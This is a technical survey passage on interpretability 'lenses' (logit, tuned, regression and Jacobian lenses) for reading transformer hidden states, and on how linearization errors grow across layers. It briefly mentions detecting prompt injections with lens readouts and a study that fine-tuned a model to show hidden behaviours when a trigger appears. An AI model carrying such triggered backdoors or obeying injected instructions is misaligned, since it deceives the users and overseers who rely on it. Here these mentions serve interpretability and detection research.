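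Belrose and colleagues give two explanations for the logit lens's errors. First, the average of what the later layers add may be far from zero, and the lens leaves it out. In the toy model, if the later layers added (0, 3, 0) on every input, the lens would underrate "Paris" by 3. Second, the stream drifts, meaning that the pattern of which entries vary, and which vary together, changes gradually from layer to layer and often sharply at the last one. A few entries also vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two such entries appear at layer 4 and dominate the stream's statistics. The unembedding suits the final layer's stream, so it may decode an earlier layer's stream incorrectly.

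### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues replace the identity with a trained affine map for each layer, which they call a translator:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=W_U\,\text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ can stand in for the average of the dropped updates, and the matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate, stretch and mix directions. In the "Rome" and "Paris" example, a matrix that adds the third entry to the second recovers the correct final stream. Training chooses the map that minimizes

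$$\mathbb E\left[D_{KL}\left(p_{\text{final}}\;\|\;p_{\text{lens}}\right)\right]$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output distribution $p_{\text{final}}$, not the actual next token, so training does not reward it for correcting the model's errors.

The translators start as the identity and train for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million in total. Where possible, the tokens come from the validation split of the model's pretraining data. Training a full set of translators for one model took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. Because the lens reuses the model's unembedding, the matrix for each layer of GPT-2 small has only 590,000 numbers, while a new unembedding would have 39 million.

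Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on GPT-NeoX and models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia families, with up to 20 billion parameters, using 16.4 million tokens per model. Its perplexity was substantially lower than the logit lens's, including on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and its bias was much lower. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss in performance. In Pythia 12B, this loss was larger when the statistics of the two layers' streams differed more (Spearman correlation −0.78), which supports the drift explanation.

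A tuned lens can still work after its model is fine-tuned. Belrose and colleagues trained translators on LLaMA 13B and used them with Vicuna's unembedding on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On text like LLaMA's training data, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna. On chat conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

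Belrose and colleagues define prediction depth as the number of layers after which a readout's top guess stops changing. In Pythia 12B, examples that the model learned later in training tended to have a greater prediction depth. With the tuned lens, this correlation was positive on all eleven reported tasks, from 0.16 to 0.66. The logit lens gave a lower correlation on eight of them and a negative one on two. Belrose and colleagues also used the readouts to detect prompt injections, hidden instructions that tell the model to give a wrong answer. Detection was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, but a simpler detector that used only the residual stream at a middle layer did as well on those five.

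### Do the lens and the model use the same directions?

Low perplexity shows that a lens reproduces the model's output, but interventions are needed to test whether it relies on the same information as the model. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the directions in the stream that matter most to the tuned lens. They required each new direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, and measured its importance by how much the lens's output changed when they replaced the stream's value along it with the average value. They then made the same replacement in the real model and ran the remaining layers.

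At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. Every direction that was important to the lens was also important to the model. But even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the later layers use some information that the lens ignores.

In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most important directions at one position with the values from another text and checked whether the outputs of the lens and the model shifted in similar ways. Agreement increased towards the later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens throughout. The similarity measure compares only the direction of the two shifts, not their size, so a lens can do well on this test and still greatly overestimate or underestimate the effect of an intervention.

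### Fitting maps between layers by regression

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted maps from the stream at any layer $\ell$ to the stream at any later layer $\ell'$ by minimizing the squared error

$$\sum_s\left\|A\,h_\ell^{(s)}-h_{\ell'}^{(s)}\right\|^2$$

over 9,000 Wikipedia sentences $s$, with one random position from each. The regression takes much less compute than training a tuned lens, and one can apply the result between two intermediate layers as well as at the output. It also optimizes something different. Squared error counts every entry of the stream, including those that the unembedding ignores, while the KL divergence counts only what changes the prediction.

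For early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2, the fitted maps gave the same top token as the full model 28 to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, their agreement with the full model was more than 20 percentage points higher than the identity map's. The gap was wider in BERT, which predicts hidden words. When a hidden word follows "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", BERT's top answers are months. At the twelfth of its 24 layers, the identity map gives "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors", while the fitted map gives 2009, 2008 and 2010. Across 50 sentences, Yom Din and colleagues judged 85.4% of the fitted maps' guesses grammatically plausible, compared with 52.8% for the identity map.

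The maps mostly carried over to other text. When Yom Din and colleagues fitted them on Wikipedia and tested them on news, or the other way round, agreement with GPT-2's top token fell by 5.5 to 8%, while agreement with BERT's hardly changed. A follow-up, *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024), gives the map a bottleneck of 1% of the residual stream's width, which would be 16 dimensions in the largest GPT-2.

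Yom Din and colleagues also linearized one type of component at a time in all the later layers of a 24-layer GPT-2. Replacing attention did the least damage, even though the replacement can't use information from earlier positions. They suggest that the early attention layers have often gathered most of the context a prediction needs. However, this result is an average over next-word predictions in Wikipedia sentences, and it could be very different for a task in which the model has to select something from the prompt late in the network.

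### What does a fitted map add?

The regression has a closed form that shows what it adds to the logit lens. Let $u$ be the sum of the later updates, so that the final stream is $h+u$. The matrix with the smallest squared error is

$$A=\mathbb E[(h+u)h^\top]\;\mathbb E[hh^\top]^{-1}=I+\mathbb E[uh^\top]\;\mathbb E[hh^\top]^{-1}$$

The identity term is the logit lens. The second term is the best linear prediction of the dropped updates, given the current state. The tuned lens has no such formula because it minimizes a different loss, but its map also improves on the identity by approximating the effect of the later layers.

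A fitted map can predict the output correctly because it describes what the later layers compute, or because it relies on a correlation in ordinary text. In the toy model, a later MLP adds the third entry to the second, so the map describes something the model does. But suppose a later attention head brings in a number $y$ from another position, and on ordinary text $y$ tends to be about $0.8v$, where $v$ is an entry of the current state that no later component reads. The regression then fits a map that adds $0.8v$. If a researcher raises $v$ by 1, the map predicts a change of 0.8, but the real model's output doesn't change. The map reproduces outputs better than the identity does, but it is worse at predicting the effect of this intervention.

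A related problem is that a fitted map may do some of the later layers' computation itself. If a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the model may first arrive at "heart" and only several layers later at the number. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) summarizes an objection from the researchers who introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses the average derivative of the later layers. They argue that the tuned lens picks up correlations instead of causes. On prompts with unstated intermediate steps like this one, it tends to skip ahead to the final answer.

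*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) repeats the usual defence that a lens trained on the model's own output can't learn anything the model hasn't computed. This is an advantage over a probe trained on the correct answers, but the defence applies to the whole model, not the layer under study, because the model computes the number of chambers in a later layer. According to the *Tuned Lens* library's documentation, the lens shows the best prediction possible from the intermediate state. The logit lens measures something narrower: how strongly that state, read in the output's coordinates, already favours each token.

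An experiment on weights by Belrose and colleagues suggests how much a fitted map can contribute by itself. They read each weight vector through a lens as if it were a state, and scored how similar in meaning its top tokens were. They did this for the weights of the smallest Pythia model they tested and for randomly shuffled versions of the same weights. The table shows three of the eight kinds of vectors.

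| Vectors | Logit lens, real weights | Logit lens, shuffled | Tuned lens, real weights | Tuned lens, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main directions of the heads' OV matrices (right singular vectors) | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| Neuron input vectors | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.126 |
| Neuron output vectors | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.163 | 0.153 |

Shuffled weights read through the tuned lens score as high as the real OV directions read through the logit lens, so the translator makes even meaningless vectors look coherent. Only the gap between real and shuffled weights counts as evidence. In Belrose and colleagues' own numbers, the tuned lens widens this gap for five of the eight kinds of vectors and narrows it for the other three, although they describe it as consistently larger with the tuned lens. Both lenses did poorly in preliminary tests on larger models.

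They also tried using the readouts to edit models. In the smallest OPT model, they switched off the 20 neurons whose output vectors had the most toxic top tokens. The share of toxic continuations fell from 50% to 39% when they chose the neurons with the tuned lens, and to 43% when they used the logit lens. The same procedure had no significant effect in four other small models.

### Lenses on newer models

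*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the first layer of the Pythia model, over 75% of the lens's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of these early guesses. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models first make statistical guesses and then refine them.

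The tuned lens could produce the common words in early readouts by itself. If a state contains little information about the next word, the affine map with the lowest KL divergence gives something close to the model's average output for every input, and the top token of that average is a common word. The constant $b_\ell$ is enough to produce this output. The readouts are good evidence that early states contain little information about the next word, and Gupta and colleagues report ablations of the lens to confirm that it reflects this information. The readouts are weaker evidence that the model itself predicts common words at that stage.

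On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens shows the valid options rising to the top in the first half of the network and the model choosing between them later. Gupta and colleagues found independent support for this by patching the residual stream from a sentiment question into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones, and the switch came at about the layer the tuned lens had indicated.

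Readouts are less useful for predicting whether an answer is correct. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens on Llama 3 8B and several Vicuna and Mistral models. Wrong answers tended to settle in later layers than right ones, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

In models that also process images or sound, the unembedding may have little to do with how the middle layers store an answer. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested such models on inputs where one source of information is misleading. In three of the models, the logit lens found almost no trace of the correct token at any layer, while trained linear probes decoded the misleading signal with 83 to 99% accuracy. The paper notes that a tuned lens might have shown more and bases its conclusions on the probes.

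Training a lens doesn't always help with image tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on 1.15 million image tokens and measured the share of interpretable readouts. Compared with the logit lens, the share rose by 1.8 percentage points for Llama 3 combined with the SigLIP image encoder, and fell for the other three model combinations. A plausible cause is that a tuned lens is trained to match the model's next-token prediction, which need not describe the image when the token is in the middle of one.

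The choice between the two lenses sometimes matters little on text. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open models can explain closed ones, repeated an analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign of a significant difference, though this check used a single random seed. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applies the logit lens to fake-news detection. It relies on the upper layers because the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word when the answer should be a letter.

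Some of the best-known findings concern which language the readouts are in. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before they produce another language. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports the opposite order for a web-browsing agent about to select a nonexistent page element. Its readout often showed the Chinese word for "search" at layer 24 and then settled on the English one. Such a readout shows which token's unembedding vector the state resembles most. Testing whether the later layers use that resemblance requires patching or ablation.

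*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested whether the logit lens can predict the result of an intervention. On five kinds of prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of", the lens never gave the correct answer in layers 0 to 15 of Gemma-2-2B, and answers began to appear around layer 18. A tuned lens found them only two to five layers earlier. A small nonlinear probe trained on the answers found some of them in much earlier layers, and reached 100% accuracy on geography, where the model gets 60% right. Either the states contain answers that the model fails to use, or the probe learned some of them from its training prompts.

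Billa then steered the model by adding a vector to the stream. This steering vector is the average difference between the streams on prompts with one answer and on prompts with other answers, so it should push the model towards the first answer. Adding it at the middle layer, a common choice, had no effect on Gemma-2-2B's factual answers. Adding it at layer 22, where the logit lens could decode the answers, changed the answer from "London" to "Paris". Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, the logit lens's highest accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

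Billa's explanation is that the steering vector's effect on the output is roughly its product with the unembedding. This is the identity assumption, which becomes more accurate in later layers because it drops fewer updates. Depth therefore explains part of the match between the layers where the lens works and those where steering works. For the five original kinds of prompts, the rank correlation across layers was 0.78, and the partial correlation controlling for depth was 0.51. For geography alone, the partial correlation was 0.37 and no longer statistically significant.

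## What does the average Jacobian of the remaining layers show?

A fitted lens can rely on correlations that the later layers never use. The model's derivatives avoid this because they measure how the output responds when one state changes and everything else stays fixed. Researchers first averaged these derivatives into a fixed linear map for one type of question at a time.

### One matrix per relation

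Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from a subject to a related object, for example from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" when it completes "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the residual stream at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and $F(s)$ the final residual stream at the position where the model predicts the object. If the layers in between are nearly linear for this relation, one matrix and one constant should work for every musician:

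$$F(s)\approx\beta Ws+b,\qquad W=\frac1n\sum_i J_i,\qquad b=\frac1n\sum_i\left(F(s_i)-J_is_i\right)$$

$J_i$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at subject $s_i$. Eight subjects per relation were enough. The prompt for each subject listed the other seven with their objects to indicate the relation.

The factor $\beta$ is larger than 1 (2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters) because the average Jacobian underestimates how far the output moves. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to LayerNorm, which doesn't pass on changes in scale. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) add that without the amplification, the average output of the reference subjects dominates and the map predicts much the same object for every subject.

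The tests covered 47 relations, using only facts that the model completes correctly. In 48% of the relations, the map's top token matched the model's for most subjects. The map did much worse on others. For example, GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched it on more than 6% of them. In the worst relations, the answers are names of people or companies, and Hernandez and colleagues suspect that there are too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

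Simpler maps did worse, including the identity (the logit lens), adding a constant, and a linear regression on the same number of examples. The regression did worse because it had only eight input vectors, one per subject, in a 4,096-dimensional space, whereas each Jacobian contains the response to a change in any direction.

To test whether the model uses the directions the map relies on, Hernandez and colleagues inverted it. Suppose the model should say "guitar" after "Miles Davis". Let $o$ be the final state for Miles Davis and $o'$ the final state for a guitarist. The edit to the subject's state is

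$$\Delta s=W^\dagger(o'-o)$$

where $W^\dagger$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of $W$. They added $\Delta s$ and ran the remaining layers of the real model. With the layer and the number of directions chosen to make edits work best, the edits succeeded on almost every relation more often than the map matched the model's predictions. Across relations, the two success rates had a correlation of 0.84.

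The maps can also show knowledge that doesn't reach the output. Hernandez and colleagues stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, then started the sentence again and had GPT-J complete it. The model gave the true answer on 2% of 11,891 such prompts. The relation's map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first on 54% of them.

The matching and editing scores both count only the first token of the object, which can make a map look better than it is. Rohweder and colleagues found that when OLMo-3-7B is asked where each of 91 people studied, it gives "University" as the first token for 54 of them. A map that always returned "University" would match the model on 59% of these people.

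### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic extended the averaging from one relation to everything a model might say. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), introduced the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, it uses the matrix

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

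Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{L,t'}$ is the final stream at the same or a later position $t'$. The average is over both positions and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the published code sums over $t'$ instead of averaging. It also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations have unusual statistics. For each prompt, fitting the lens takes one forward pass and one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream. After that, reading a state takes one matrix product.

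With $J_\ell=I$ the formula is the logit lens. The chain rule shows what the Jacobian lens adds to it. A later position can't influence an earlier one, so the derivative from a position to itself is a product over the remaining layers. For two layers with Jacobians $D_1$ and $D_2$ at that position, it is

$$(I+D_2)(I+D_1)=I+D_1+D_2+D_2D_1$$

The identity term is the path that skips both layers. The other terms are the layers' first-order effects, which the logit lens sets to zero. Derivatives with respect to later positions have no identity term, because only attention carries information to those positions. The formula resembles the sum over paths in the first section, except that $D_1$ and $D_2$ depend on the input and the average-Jacobian lens averages their product.

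The lens also has no counterpart to the relation maps' $b$, so it isn't meant to reproduce the final state. As the first section showed with $f(x)=x^2$, a derivative multiplied by its input needn't equal the output. A readout therefore ranks tokens by how strongly the state would push towards them on average, and its probabilities don't estimate the model's probabilities.

### Causes and correlations

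Gurnee and colleagues criticize the tuned lens for learning correlations and skipping intermediate steps. The question about the heart's chambers shows why the Jacobian lens might behave differently. On most text, a state that represents "heart" makes the model more likely to write "heart" now or later. It leads to "four" only in prompts like this one, so averaging over unrelated prompts keeps the effect on "heart" and loses the effect on "four". A tuned lens is trained to match the output on each prompt, so it does better by predicting "four" directly.

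That argument seems to conflict with Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, who read the lens as an approximate least-squares fit, which is itself a correlational object. Let $f$ be the map from a state $h$ to the final state, averaged over present and future positions. If $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb E\left[J_f(h)\right]=\text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

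The right side is the slope of the best linear regression. Belrose and Rigg's formula for a single MLP, in which the best slope is the average tangent slope, is a case of the same result.

The derivation treats the output as a function of $h$ alone, but in a transformer it also depends on the states $c$ at other positions. The Jacobian lens holds those fixed, while a regression doesn't. If $h$ and $c$ are jointly Gaussian and $g(h,c)$ is the output, Stein's lemma gives

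$$\underbrace{\text{Cov}(g,h)\,\Sigma_h^{-1}}_{\text{regression}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E\left[\partial_h g\right]}_{\text{average Jacobian}}+\;\mathbb E\left[\partial_c g\right]\Sigma_{ch}\,\Sigma_h^{-1}$$

$\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of $h$, and $\Sigma_{ch}$ is the covariance between $c$ and $h$. The last term is the correlational part. In the previous section's example, no later layer reads the entry $v$, but the regression gives it a weight of 0.8. That weight comes entirely from the last term, and the average Jacobian correctly gives $v$ a weight of 0.

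The Gaussian assumption causes a second gap. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer hidden states are known to be non-Gaussian, with a few entries far larger than the rest. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −1 on 90% of tokens and 9 on the other 10%. The average slope is 0.1, because the neuron is active on a tenth of the tokens, but the regression slope is 0.9, because the rare large inputs account for most of the variance. Yan and colleagues derive the size of this error and report that, in Qwen3-8B, both it and the error from nonlinearity shrink as the layer gets closer to the output. They attribute the lens's failure in early layers to the larger errors there.

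### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

Even if each Jacobian is exact, their average may resemble none of them. Suppose the later layers rotate a plane of the residual stream by 60 degrees, in one direction for half of all contexts and in the opposite direction for the other half. The average Jacobian then halves the length of every vector in that plane without rotating it, although each individual Jacobian rotates vectors and preserves their length. Ostrow and colleagues compared the singular values of individual and average Jacobians halfway through four open language models and found that the averages look unlike the individual matrices.

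They derive which directions survive. For a direction $v$ in the residual stream, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\|=a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the response to a small change along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$, between 0 and 1, is the share of that response that remains after averaging over later positions. The context coherence $\rho_c$ is the share of the result that remains after also averaging over contexts. For example, if one direction always moves the output by 1, and another moves it by +10 in 52% of contexts and by −10 in the rest, the average response to the second is 0.4. The lens therefore gives the second less than half the weight of the first, although its effect on any single prompt is ten times as large.

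A concept's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, since the model may use it differently in each context. The factors are also unrelated to how much activations vary along a direction. This fits a result from Gurnee and colleagues, cited by Ostrow and colleagues, that a few of the lens's token directions never account for more than 10% of an activation's variance.

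The theory made mostly correct predictions in small models. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden variables, and changed one property of the variables at a time. When some variables persisted longer than others, the lens ranked them by persistence in every training run. When some rotated faster from token to token, it ranked the steady ones first, with one exception in one layer. The theory was less accurate about context coherence. When a variable's meaning flipped at random half of the time, the transformer's response to it was much more consistent across contexts than predicted. They acknowledge that they tested the theory only on such toy tasks.

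Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of source and target positions in Qwen3-8B. They found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total, so the lens's average over all positions mostly reflects those pairs. Many of them link a position to itself or a near neighbour. The others involve particular positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

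They then fitted lenses from selected pairs and tested them on six tasks with known intermediate concepts. The next-token score is the number of consecutive layers, ending with the last, at which the lens's top token is the actual next token. The concept score rises with the number of layers and positions at which an intermediate concept is among the lens's top ten tokens.

| Position pairs used | Next-token score | Concept score |
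|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Largest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Largest 10% | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| Largest 1% | 0.98 | 16.5 |
| Only a position with itself | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| All except a position with itself | 0.63 | 15.0 |

Selecting the largest pairs raised the concept score on average but lowered it slightly on multi-step reasoning, the task closest to the "heart" example. Using only a state's effect on its own position gives 91% of the full concept score, so later positions add less than the definition suggests. All the lenses came from 200 examples on one model, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

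### Testing the lens's directions

Each vocabulary token has a direction in layer $\ell$, $d=J_\ell^\top w/\|J_\ell^\top w\|$, where $w$ is the token's unembedding vector. One can add this direction to a state, remove the state's component along it, or swap the components along two tokens' directions. For example, the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" never mentions Italy. If the model computes "Italy" as an intermediate step and later layers read it from that token's direction, swapping the "Italy" and "Japan" components in a middle layer should change the answer from the euro to the yen.

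*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports that Gurnee and colleagues found one continuous band of middle layers in which the readouts are interpretable and such edits change what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues liken the contents of this band to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose as the basis of conscious access.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on a task with a known answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to show hidden behaviours when the prompt contains a trigger. For each layer, they took the main directions in which the weights had changed, turned them into tokens with each lens, and looked up the rank of a word that names the behaviour. The word's median rank across layers was better with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. The Jacobian lens rarely helped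 when they combined all layers into one list, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

A refined version, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, did better. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and adds up the eight averages with fitted weights. It also replaces the ordinary gradient with a backward pass based on layer-wise relevance propagation, to limit the noise that builds up through normalizations and gated MLPs. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' test, it improved on the logit lens in all 12 settings and put a word for the behaviour among the top ten tokens in 11. But its weights are fitted to make the lens show the intermediate step on a set of labelled prompts, so it is less independent of a training objective than the original.

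### Why some relations decode linearly

Rohweder and colleagues used a variant of the lens to explain the uneven results of Hernandez and colleagues, which they reproduced on OLMo-3-7B. The relation map matched the model on 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They propose that a relation decodes linearly when the subject's state already makes the answer prominent, before the prompt names any relation. On this account, the uneven results need not mean that some relations are more linear than others.

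Their entity lens averages Jacobians over entities of one type, such as countries, each in the prompt "{} is known for". They applied it to a subject's state and recorded the rank of the model's answer to a question about the relation. Although the lens was built without the relation or its answers, its score across 28 relations had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how often the relation's own map matched the model. Controlling for the number of possible answers and the frequency of the answer tokens raised the correlation to 0.78.

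Maps for the gender of a name match the model far more often than the entity lens predicts. The lens predicts a low match rate because no name is chiefly known for its gender, but the actual rate is high because there are only two possible answers. Maps for parents and chief executives match less often than predicted because there are hundreds of possible answers. A relation map can therefore match the model because the question is easy, so a high match rate alone doesn't show that the model stores the relation as a linear map.

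### Looped transformers

Wang and Reid tested the lens on models that have more remaining layers because they apply the same layers repeatedly. Counting each application as a separate layer, Ouro-2.6B has 192 layers because it runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 repeats a core of four layers, 16 times in these experiments, and has 68 layers including those outside the core. They compared these models with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers.

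In all three models, the average Jacobian shrinks with distance from its target because the responses to different prompts point in different directions and cancel. On a scale where the identity matrix has size 1, the average Jacobian in Ouro has a size of 1.24 one layer before its target, and between 0.13 and 0.3 when the target is more than one loop away. In Qwen, the matrix that spans 39 layers has a size of 0.46 and is useless as a substitute for those layers, because its top token matches the model's on only 2% of tokens.

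The average Jacobian still carries particular concepts. Wang and Reid used the riddle about the boot-shaped country and checked that both the starting and the target state represent "Italy". They then asked whether the lens matrix between the two states preserves this concept.

| Transport | Layers apart | Cosine with the true target state | "Italy" survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle to end | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
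| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, from loop 2 to loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The matrix that loses the concept reproduces the overall state better than the matrix that preserves it. A linear map's fit to the whole state is therefore a poor indicator of whether it preserves the few directions relevant to a circuit analysis.

Wang and Reid attribute the loss to Ouro's training, which requires a readable prediction at the end of every loop. Each loop turns its results into something close to output tokens, and the next loop converts them back nonlinearly. A lens fitted to the final layer showed only punctuation during the first three loops, as if nothing were there, but lenses fitted to the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop on. In Huginn, no lens reached further than about two repetitions of the core.

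The same limits apply to interventions. In Ouro, an edit must continue through all remaining loops, because each loop tends to rebuild the original content. In Huginn, editing only within the last two or so repetitions works as well as editing throughout. Swaps in Huginn redirected content that the model had computed itself 98% of the time, but in 97 attempts the model never reported a concept that the researchers had injected from outside.

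<!-- Note for the editor: I did not use page S4 (the Gurnee et al. paper). The researcher's note says the tool refused a copy of that paper as "not to be used", and I could not tell whether that covers the paper itself. The lens is described from the other pages instead. Missing for that reason: the variant that freezes attention, the exact layer range, and the original swap success rates. If the paper may be used, these can be added. -->

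## How does the error grow across many layers?

Circuits usually run through many layers, so a linear map has to stay accurate when other approximate maps come before and after it. Errors from separate layers can add up, grow, shrink or cancel on the way to the output.

### Carrying an error through the remaining layers

Let $J_\ell$ be the Jacobian of the update that layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream. The layer keeps the old stream and adds to it, so a small change in the stream passes through as a multiplication by $I+J_\ell$. Across layers 1 to $L$, the change is multiplied by

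$$T=(I+J_L)\cdots(I+J_2)(I+J_1)$$

Now suppose a linearization gives $J_\ell+E_\ell$ in place of $J_\ell$. The error $E_\ell$ stands for whatever the method misses in that layer, such as a shift in an attention pattern that it holds fixed. With two layers, multiplying out gives

$$\hat T-T=E_2(I+J_1)+(I+J_2)E_1+E_2E_1$$

In one dimension, with $J=0.2$ and $E=0.05$ in both layers, the true factor is 1.2² = 1.44 and the approximate one is 1.25² = 1.5625. The terms with one error account for 0.12 of the difference, and the product of the two errors accounts for the remaining 0.0025.

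With $L$ layers, dropping every term that contains two or more errors leaves one term per layer:

$$\hat T-T\approx\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\underbrace{(I+J_L)\cdots(I+J_{\ell+1})}_{\text{carries the error to the output}}\;E_\ell\;\underbrace{(I+J_{\ell-1})\cdots(I+J_1)}_{\text{determines what reaches layer }\ell}$$

The size of $E_\ell$ alone therefore doesn't determine how much it matters, because the later layers can stretch or shrink it. Ostrow and colleagues describe this stretching with a quantity from the study of dynamical systems, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent:

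$$\chi=\frac1n\log s$$

Here $s$ is the factor by which $n$ layers stretch a small perturbation. An exponent of 0.095 means that an error grows by about 10% per layer, which makes it 2.6 times as large after ten layers. If each layer instead shrinks the error by 10%, 35% of it remains after ten layers.

The formula treats each $J_\ell$ as fixed. In a real model, an error in the stream also changes the Jacobians of later layers, so a large error in an early layer can make the later maps wrong too.

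### From 5% per layer to 80% overall

Suppose each of 12 layers adds an error of 5% of the stream's length, and later layers stretch the error by the same factor as the stream. If all the errors point in the same direction as the stream, the total error is 1.05¹² − 1, or about 80%. The first-order formula gives 12 × 5% = 60%, because it leaves out products of several errors, which make up a quarter of the total. If the errors point in independent random directions, the squares of their lengths add, and the total is 5% × √12, or about 17%.

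If the 5% error is measured relative to a layer's update, it is a smaller fraction of the residual stream, because the update is usually shorter than the stream. For an update a fifth as long as the stream, the error is 1% of the stream per layer.

| Error of each layer | Total over 12 layers, aligned | Total over 12 layers, independent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the stream | 80% | 17% |
| 5% of an update a fifth as long as the stream | 13% | 3.5% |

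Under these assumptions, the figures for aligned errors are upper bounds and those for independent errors are typical values. None of them was measured. Real errors can be much larger than 5%. The linear maps that Oskin fitted to whole layers miss at least 67% of each update's length. If each update were a fifth as long as the stream, the error would be 13% of the stream per layer, and about 46% over 12 layers even if the errors were independent.

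Some experiments that linearized several layers at once found more damage than the single-layer results suggest, and others found less. Balogh replaced MLPs in GPT-2 Medium with linear maps, which together did far more damage than expected from their separate effects, probably because each map received inputs unlike those it was fitted to.

*Accordion* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that runs some of its layers twice. The researchers removed what a layer adds in its second pass, first for one layer at a time and then for three together, and measured the increase in cross-entropy loss in thousandths of a nat.

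| Layers removed | Sum of three separate increases | Increase when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 |
| 10, 14, 18 | 9.56 | 9.13 |

In the four groups of neighbouring layers that the researchers tested, the sum of the layers' individual effects was 3.1 to 6.5 times their joint effect. For layers four apart, the sum was close to the joint effect. The researchers conclude that the layers can't be treated as independent, but they note that these results don't explain why the layers interact.

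### Counting paths

Multiplying out the exact product $T$ shows how much a weight-based analysis leaves out. Each bracket contributes either $I$, which skips a layer, or $J_\ell$, which passes through it, so each term in the expansion is one path from input to output. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 paths. Counting its 12 heads per layer separately raises the number to about 10¹⁷. In Pythia's parallel blocks, a path can use attention, the MLP or neither, so 12 blocks give 3¹² = 531,441 paths.

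A virtual weight between the first and last layers keeps only the path that skips everything in between. The table shows how the paths through 24 sublayers would add up if passing through any sublayer made a vector five times shorter and the resulting vectors all pointed in the same direction.

| Sublayers on the path | Number of paths | Size of each | Combined size |
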